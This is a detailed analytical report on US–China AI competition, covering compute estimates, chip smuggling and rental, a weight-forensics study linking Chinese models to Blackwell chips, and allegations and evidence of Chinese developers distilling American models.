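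The Chinese government put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). This equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or half as many if they count 8-bit operations. The 16-bit result is fairly close to the total of 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's first three rows. Official statistics probably miss some smuggled chips, so they should be somewhat lower than the analysts' figures. A speaker at a conference in Hunan gave a figure of 2,592 exaflops for September 2026, or 2.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, according to a Bulgarian newspaper report, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

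American companies have far more computing power than China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. It separately estimates that Google's self-designed chips amount to almost four million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's total for all of China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Some of the chips in these American totals serve Chinese customers, so rented compute can be counted on both sides of the comparison.

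The size of the American lead in compute depends on what one counts. The 16 million H100-equivalents in King's figures are about nine times the 1.8 million inside China. King puts Chinese ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of American ownership, which would make the ratio more than 20 to one. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Chinese models lag by only six or seven months despite these gaps, which suggests that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model is.

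### Whether smuggling makes a difference

Smuggled chips make up a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3%, and the top of its interval is 8%. All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as one American developer, xAI. Ending the smuggling would hardly change the overall balance between the US and China.

A training run, however, needs only enough chips in one place for a few months, not a large share of the world's supply. xAI used around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. This is about 15% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in. Smuggled chips are also the more advanced ones, since legal or obsolete chips aren't worth the risk of prison. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10%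 of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

So it matters how scattered the smuggled chips are. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and orders of that size mostly supply universities and small companies. But investment documents that Bloomberg reviewed in 2025 described 39 planned data centres in western China with 115,000 H100s and H200s, about 80,500 of them at one state-owned site in Xinjiang. These were plans, and local officials in China have often approved more projects than were built. However, Chinese companies have built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, according to the Hindustan Times article on Nvidia chips. Industry insiders quoted in the article said these clusters still fell far short of demand for training. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters, so chips that fail may be hard to repair.

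Smuggling was probably less useful to the leading developers than these numbers suggest, because they could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia until November 2026. A company that could rent would mainly want smuggled chips for work that had to stay in China, such as work with sensitive user data. Military laboratories had more reason to smuggle, and so did companies that expected the US government to ban these rentals.

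## What the published model files reveal about chips and teachers

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported traces of Blackwell chips in the files of six Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a payments company part-owned by Alibaba. His Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, is good evidence that these developers had access to the chips, but it cannot show whether they smuggled or rented them. Other researchers have looked for signs of American teacher models, mostly in the Chinese models' answers, and their evidence is much weaker.

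### How starting values identify a chip

Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with numbers that look random. A generator calculates them from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, splits this job among many threads that run in parallel. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has, and it determines which weight gets each number.

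Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker puts its first three numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who knows the sequence and finds its second number at position 49 can tell that there were 48 workers. On real chips, the workers are threads. An H100 has 132 processing units and a B200 has 148, and each unit has room for 2,048 threads, so the H100 has 270,336 workers and the B200 has 303,104.

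Training changes most of a model's starting values, but not always all of them. A model has a table with a row of numbers for each token, and training can leave a row unchanged if its token never appears in the training text. Elsewhere the final values resemble the starting ones only faintly, but even a faint resemblance is strong evidence when there are enough weights. If the starting and final values have a correlation of r across n weights, the match is about r√n standard deviations above chance. A correlation of 0.1 across a million weights is therefore about 100 standard deviations above chance.

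DePue didn't know the seeds, so he searched roughly six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then checked the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search. In the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user asked about recovering a seed from a model's weights and was told it "wouldn't be possible" without a record of the seed.

Such a large search will produce some strong matches by chance. The best of N chance matches should be slightly below √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for six trillion, and DePue allows for about 8. His results are too strong to be coincidences, since the weakest test he reports reaches 20 sigma and his strongest results for the six models range from 49 to 1,385.

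### The tests on real chips

DePue also ran the software on physical chips. He found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from April 2026, so he could compare how two chips had laid out the same sequence. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 of V3's surviving values and a B300 did not, according to a Russian article, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, and the H100 reproduced none. Of the other 24 rows, 16 still correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly changed eight. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

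For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows DePue tested. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. One was Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has the same layout as Kimi K3. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of that model's training.

The table shows when each developer's models changed, with DePue's estimates of how many chips each training run needed:

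| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Compatible chips | Estimated number of chips (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | V4 Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
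| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the six models probably represent five large training runs. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, comes from the older Hopper weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore both seem to have had access to at least two types of Blackwell system.

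The newest models DePue could examine from Alibaba, Z.AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips. He found no Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0. Its developer, the delivery company Meituan, says it trained the model entirely on specialised AI chips. According to Kasanmascheff, DePue also recovered no trace from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the lack of a trace does not show what hardware DeepSeek used.

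Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came closer to the American frontier in CAISI's tests than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. DePue's results suggest that Z.AI trained it on Hopper chips. If so, the company did better with older hardware, which suggests that Blackwell chips did not determine which Chinese developer had the stronger result. The Hopper chips could have been lawful purchases, because the method can't distinguish between the H800, the H200 and the main version of the H100, which all have the same number of processing units.

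### From starting values to training runs

The trace shows which type of chip generated the starting weights, a step that takes very little of the total computing time. In principle, DeepSeek could have generated V4-Flash's starting weights on one rented B300 and then trained the model on thousands of older chips.

The 24 models with disclosed hardware make this less likely. For each one, the chip that DePue's method identified as the source of the starting values matched the hardware the developer had disclosed. If more than about 12% of models were trained on a different type of chip from the one that generated their starting values, the chance of 24 matches in a row would be below 5%. A developer with restricted chips may behave differently from one that openly describes its hardware, but it would still need a reason to start a model on one type of chip and train it on another. DePue concludes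 that the trace supports the inference that Blackwells did the training but doesn't prove it. I think they probably did much of it, at least for most of these models.

Direct proof would be much harder to get. Different types of chip can produce slightly different results during training, but an investigator would have to repeat the training to use those differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to reproduce training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. The method worked on models with 23 million and 117 million weights, using records from whoever trained them. Nobody outside DeepSeek has such records for V4-Flash.

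The method can also miss Blackwell use. If a developer started a model on H800s and did all the later training on Blackwells, the starting values would still match Hopper. So the results for Alibaba and Z.AI do not rule out that those companies had Blackwell chips. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed suggest that it at least planned to use many.

The only alternative to the Blackwells that DePue has identified is AMD's MI300X, which normally has 304 processing units but produces the same layouts when only 148 or 152 are active. He could rule it out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips calculate some values slightly differently. Of 377 preserved values where the two disagree, 363 match Nvidia and none match AMD. He couldn't tell the chips apart this way for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because the developers would have needed the same unusual setting across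 the whole cluster that created the weights. That objection is a little weaker for the four models that match 152 units, since 152 is exactly half of 304. The MI300X is also under US export controls, so even this explanation would mean the developers had restricted chips.

### Where the chips were, and how many

The files also cannot show who owned the chips or where they were. A chip rented in Johor would produce the same numbers as one smuggled into Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it an open secret that Blackwells reach China "whether physically or virtually".

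Headlines have often gone further. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* opens by claiming that the models "were trained on" restricted chips. It later explains that the developers may also have used other chips, that the restricted chips may have been in offshore data centres, and that the developers may have broken no law.

The study makes some earlier accusations more believable. In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 match a GB300 or a GB200. This supports his claim about the type of chip, but not his claims that Moonshot acquired servers or used any in Thailand.

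Estimates of how many chips a run needed also depend on whether the same chips did the training. DePue calculated each model's training compute using the rule of six operations per active weight per training token. He assumed the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048, which supports the arithmetic. But nobody outside the companies knows how long the newer runs lasted.

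Some press accounts give higher numbers than DePue's best estimates in the table, which add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000 for the five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The newspapers may have used a different version of the report, which was revised at least once, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The Vanguard also reports that the researchers said they weren't confident in the estimates.

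DePue's estimates are equivalent to roughly 15,000 to 21,000 H100s, and even the higher total is small compared with China's supply. The range is 2–3% of the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in by the end of 2025, and less than 2% of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. Either source could have supplied all five runs many times over, so the quantity doesn't help to identify the route. At DePue's price of about $70,000 per chip, the five clusters would have cost more than half a billion dollars to buy, and final runs are only part of what developers spend on chips.

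### Checks and replies

DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he doesn't name them, according to *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, from the Vietnamese outlet Soha. Both companies, one of which used to employ DePue, compete with the Chinese developers. Their stake in the outcome matters less here than in most disputes over Chinese AI, because anyone can download the models and repeat the calculations.

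As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Soha cites an analysis by New Runtime, which found that DePue's public code included data for five sets of weights but not for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers his scripts and test results to reviewers on request. With the seeds, a full replication would be fairly cheap because it needs only a few hours on rented chips. For now, the case is strongest for V4-Flash, for which DePue tested a physical chip and could rule out AMD.

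The Vanguard found no comment from the companies in the coverage it reviewed. Some of the coverage quotes Nvidia as saying that alleged smuggling for DeepSeek "seems far-fetched", but China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) shows that Nvidia was responding to a different report, from December 2025. A year after that report, Jensen Huang testified to the Senate about smuggling and remote access, in what Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) called an "admission". Chinese developers could settle much of the question by publishing their hardware records, as DeepSeek did in part for V3.

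### Models that give the wrong name

Distillation leaves no comparable trace in a model's files, because the student model starts from its own weights and learns from the teacher's text as it would from any other text.

Stolen weights would be easier to recognise. If a developer copied another company's model and trained it further, some of the original starting values could remain, just as Kimi K3.1-Pro shares its seed with Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic could compare suspicious Chinese models with their own private files, but neither has announced a match.

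People looking for a teacher have therefore had to study what the models write. Some Chinese models have called themselves ChatGPT or Claude. A model has no record of how its developer made it, so it answers a question about its name with words that were likely in its training data. Many people still took it as strong evidence of a teacher when DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, often called itself ChatGPT.

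A developer can end up with ChatGPT's name in that data without sending ChatGPT a question. Since late 2022 people have posted ChatGPT's answers on forums, in blogs and in public collections of training examples, and many of those answers include phrases such as "as an AI model developed by OpenAI". A developer that gathers text from the web collects these answers too, and pretraining on them teaches the model that questions to a chatbot about its identity are often followed by "ChatGPT". Developers usually correct this later with examples that contain the right name, but the correction can fail, especially in another language or after an unusual prompt.

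American models have also misidentified themselves. In December 2023 xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally trained on some of it. The same month, Google's Gemini Pro told users who asked in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin, but few people concluded that Google had distilled a Chinese model.

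A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Suppose that 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes use its name, and so do 40% of models that only learned from the web. Someone who put the chance of distillation at 50% should then raise it to 60% after seeing a model use the name. A model that calls itself Claude is probably somewhat stronger evidence, because there is less of Claude's text online. But a careful distiller would remove the teacher's name from the training examples, so the most systematic distillation might leave the fewest wrong names.

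### Similar answers and tests of descent

Researchers at Peking University, the Chinese developer 01.AI and other institutions tried to measure these signs more systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). One test uses prompts designed to make models contradict themselves about their identity. The other compares the style, structure and content of the models' answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

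Most of the well-known models showed high "distillation degrees". The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, so the results don't divide neatly between American and Chinese models. The measure's name also implies that one model learned from another, but two models can give similar answers because both learned from the same websites, or because both developers paid people to write the same kind of polite, well-organised answer.

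The study also found higher scores in base models, which have completed only pretraining, than in models with further training. This fits the web explanation. Developers who collect a teacher's answers usually use them in the later stages, so if those answers were the main cause, later training should raise the scores. But a developer could also put a teacher's text into pretraining, so the finding doesn't rule out deliberate distillation.

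Tests of writing style have a similar problem. In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. The same test found that Microsoft's Phi-4 resembled none of the models it covered, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training. But Microsoft had trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic data, much of it generated with OpenAI's GPT-4, so the test had missed a publicly known teacher.

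In May 2025 the developer Sam Paech compared the words and phrases that models overuse. He found that DeepSeek's updated R1 wrote less like OpenAI's models and more like Google's Gemini than the original R1 had, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched teachers. The web as a whole can't have changed that much in the four months between the two versions, so it is a less likely explanation for the shift. But DeepSeek might have changed its filters, bought different data or rewarded a different style, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

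Controlled experiments are more informative because the researchers know which teacher each model learned from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the outputs of teacher models and then tried to identify the teacher. Shared words and phrases were unreliable, but patterns of grammar, such as the order in which a model tends to use nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. However, the researchers chose from a short list of possible teachers, and each small model had learned its task from just one. A commercial Chinese model may have learned from several teachers, from human writers and from its own earlier versions.

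A company can make its outputs easier to trace with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that follows a secret rule. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows that a student can pick up this bias, and that the bias is detectable with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text carried the watermark. A match would be much better evidence than a wrong name or a familiar style, because ordinary writing would not produce the bias. The developer could still say it had found the watermarked answers on the web, so the American company would also need records of who had requested them.

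## What company logs and Chinese documents show about distillation

American developers log the requests sent to their models, and in 2026 Anthropic used its logs to accuse seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Chinese researchers have also described in papers how they train models on the outputs of American models. These records leave little doubt that distillation is common, but they provide much less evidence of how much of China's progress it explains.

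### The accounts that Anthropic traced

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An exchange is a request and the model's response. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three developers reached the model through resellers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

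| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Grounds for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers on politically sensitive topics | Accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
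| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic also cites internet addresses and, in some cases, other companies that saw the same actors on their platforms. It claims "high confidence" in all three attributions.

The MiniMax case is the most detailed because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the campaign's match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence than the switch.

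DeepSeek's count is too low to be strong evidence by itself. A hundred programmers who each sent Claude 50 requests a day would reach 150,000 in a month. The content of the requests is stronger evidence. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which can give a developer scores for the later stages of training. They also asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

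The 16 million exchanges are not much text by pretraining standards. US agencies later wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", or very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, the three campaigns produced about 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 10 trillion in the background section's example run. But developers mostly use a teacher model's answers after pretraining, when they need far fewer examples, so the value of the answers depends on how much the new model learns from each one.

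### The September counts

Anthropic's later figures are much higher. In June it wrote to the Senate accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, quotes its description of the campaign as the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi:

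| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, 12 times the February figure. Anthropic gives no counts for the other two companies. It says that SenseTime, best known for facial recognition, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax collected such transcripts by running a resale service through a shell company.

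Not all of the 190 million exchanges were training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, equal to about an eighth of its average traffic to Claude, and it saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and research model designs. This breaks Anthropic's rules, but it is ordinary programming and research, not distillation.

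If Anthropic is right about the forwarding, people who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service in mid-2026 may sometimes have been testing Claude. This can't have affected CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers.

The resellers' customers are also hard to tell apart. When Anthropic closed one group of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The payment details of such an account may identify only the reseller. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the content of the requests, and it could have attributed some of them to the wrong company. It is less likely to have invented or misread a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

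The increase since February is not a reliable measure of growth. The figures cover different periods and companies, Anthropic may have become better at spotting resellers, and the later totals include forwarded customer requests.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

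In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which has long pressed for tougher policy towards Beijing. In the memo, as quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had found methods to bypass OpenAI's access restrictions. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and a little to Russia.

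The same month, Google's security researchers described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Google did not attribute the campaign to a named Chinese developer.

Of the three disclosures Lawfare lists together, only OpenAI's and Anthropic's directly support each other, because both companies accuse DeepSeek and each has its own logs. This is the best corroboration so far, but the two disclosures are not fully independent, since Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers.

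### The US government's accusation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to a Reuters report summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

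The NSA (2026) made the most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models.

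Some of the advisory's claims fit poorly with the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory says that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and it lists the American models that DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by the end of January 2025, before most of the listed models came out. Claude 3.7, for example, was released in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Of the listed models, DeepSeek could have used only older versions of GPT-4 to train the original V3 and R1, though it could have used the newer ones for later updates.

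The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true but needs a similar qualification. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Fable's answers could only have been used in the last weeks of training. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it mentions is by Z.AI, which gave up. The agencies may have had better information, but they did not publish it.

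The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research or work on data. A model's answers are also cheap to buy. At OpenAI's list price in late 2024, a billion tokens of GPT-4o's output cost about $10,000. The agencies have a better argument if they mean what OpenAI spent on building the teacher model, but no developer includes its competitors' research in its own training costs.

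The advisory adds less independent evidence than readers might expect from three agencies. For example, it repeats Anthropic's February report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies probably have intelligence of their own, but readers can't tell which claims rest on it.

The advisory also does not establish that Beijing directed the campaigns. It says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld notes is an inference, not a documented finding. Rozen and Vicens (2026) point out in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that the accusation came shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, and the April one shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. The administration may have been trying to gain leverage in the talks, but the timing does not show that the accusations are false.

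### The replies, and the talks in Chengdu

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Replying to an earlier accusation in July, Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). That denial leaves open whether Moonshot used Claude's answers for part of the training.

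The Chinese government has answered the allegations in two ways. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to "self-reliance". The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The Commerce Ministry comes close to conceding that Chinese companies distil American models and denying only that this is wrong.

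US Commerce Department officials had taken much the same position in private in July 2026, when they warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some collection of American models' outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. It said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, is the source for this account and attributes the Chinese response to a single US official.

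According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have since asked Beijing's industry regulator where the line falls between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection for training. They may have worried about crossing it, or only about American sanctions.

### What Chinese papers and official documents describe

The same investigation, published on 17 November 2026, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These are in one respect better evidence than the logs, because the researchers were describing their own work, mostly had no reason to claim falsely that they had used an American model as a teacher, and published much of their work where anyone can check it.

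In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A university group could therefore try to improve a fairly large model, with 72 billion weights, using a small data set. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

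The second example is Alibaba, which the US government later accused. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Alibaba therefore can't plausibly claim that it never trained on the outputs of American models. But the paper doesn't show that Alibaba trained its best models the same way.

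The Straits Times also reports that Chinese companies now sell software that automates distillation and that specialist workers prepare the training material. This suggests that distillation has become an ordinary industrial service, which is hard to see from Anthropic's logs of a few large developers.

Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with military links, drawing partly on material from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Researchers in one military cyber unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could do the same work inside military networks. A group at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media, according to Military Times.

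The teacher models in these examples are often old or small, and the student models mostly do narrow tasks. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. The papers show how widespread distillation is in China, but they contain little evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek train models that come within months of the frontier.

In these documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that included guidance supporting distillation for industrial use. A factory could follow that guidance by distilling DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows it. The documents show that the government favours distillation because it makes AI cheaper to use, but they contain no evidence that the government runs the campaigns against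 Claude.

### The accusers' interests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse, and cheap Chinese open-weight models take business from all three. Anthropic also has a policy reason to attribute Chinese progress to distillation, because doing so makes export controls, which it has consistently supported, look more effective. In February it complained that people were taking Chinese progress as evidence that the controls had failed. It argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

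No independent auditor has published a check of the logs. An auditor could examine a sample of the requests, and the metadata linking them to each company, without making customers' data public. A lawsuit would also test the evidence, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had preferred lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

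On the other hand, the disclosures do not flatter Anthropic. The September report implies that Anthropic's defences let through about 190 million unauthorised exchanges, all after the company announced better detection in February. If Anthropic only wanted to discredit its rivals, it could have told a story that made it look more competent. The named developers could also rebut specific dates and counts, but they have mostly said nothing.

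American companies disagree about how to treat distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended it as an essential technique and asked policymakers to target only unlawful extraction. In August Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer and highlighted the distillation used in its training, according to Caixin Global. These companies have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to developers who distil and Hugging Face hosts the resulting models.

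American developers also built their models partly on other people's work, often without permission. Authors, artists and media companies have sued several of them, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. This makes it harder for the companies to present themselves as simple victims, but it doesn't make their logs less accurate. Copying public web pages is also different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, though the difference may matter little to authors whose books were pirated.

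### The main reason, or one of several

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each had reason to favor their own side's account.

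The official's claim assumes that the gap has narrowed. The model tests show clear narrowing only in cyber, and even there the autumn figures may show the opposite. A better question is how much longer the gap would be without distillation. The logs aren't enough to work this out, because they record which answers left Anthropic's servers but not which ones a developer used in training or how much its model improved. Even a Just Security article that argues for sanctions concedes that the benefit is hard to measure from the outside.

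The number of exchanges a company had with Claude is a poor guide to how good its models are. Alibaba had by far the most in Anthropic's September report, but the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI. In February MiniMax's count was almost 90 times DeepSeek's. If the volume of distillation largely determined how good a model was, Alibaba and MiniMax should have been well ahead. But these figures cover only the traffic to Claude that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

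The skills that the campaigns targeted don't settle the matter either. Most of the developers sought skill at coding and at long tasks with software tools, and their models still do worse on long tasks than on school mathematics. Perhaps distillation transferred little of this ability, or the developers may have concentrated on these skills because their models were weak in them, and Chinese models would be even further behind without distillation.

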